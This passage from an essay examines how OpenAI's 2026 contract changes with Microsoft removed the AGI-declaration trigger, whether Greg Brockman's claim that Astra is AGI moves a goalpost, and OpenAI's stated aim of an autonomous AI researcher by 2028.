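The April contract has a good commercial explanation. In February, Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, but Microsoft had exclusive rights until AGI. The new terms let OpenAI do so immediately and gave Microsoft payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer stop. Both companies were planning years of spending, so they had good reason to prefer fixed dates to an event that experts could dispute indefinitely.

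Dropping the trigger therefore simplified the commercial terms and did not, strictly speaking, move a goalpost. OpenAI had not declared AGI under the old terms, and the new ones did not make AGI easier or harder to reach. But they removed the only arrangement that obliged OpenAI to convince outsiders. If Astra had come out under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. By September, Brockman could say "we're there" without anyone having to check. The change also means he can't be suspected of saying it to get out of paying Microsoft.

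Brockman's own statement is a better candidate for a moved goalpost. OpenAI published the charter's definition itself and treated meeting it as sufficient for AGI. Nobody has shown that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, yet the company's president says that AGI is here. In his defence, he spoke for himself, made no formal declaration and never claimed that Astra met the charter's definition. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", is also loose enough that he might sincerely think Astra meets it. The fairest description is that Brockman personally accepted a lower standard than the one his company had published. OpenAI has not said whether it agrees with him.

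OpenAI's next target may be just as hard to check. In late 2025 Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they did not want to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI", and would instead define such a researcher when the time came. Outsiders can judge whether OpenAI has met that target only if the company publishes its definition before announcing success.
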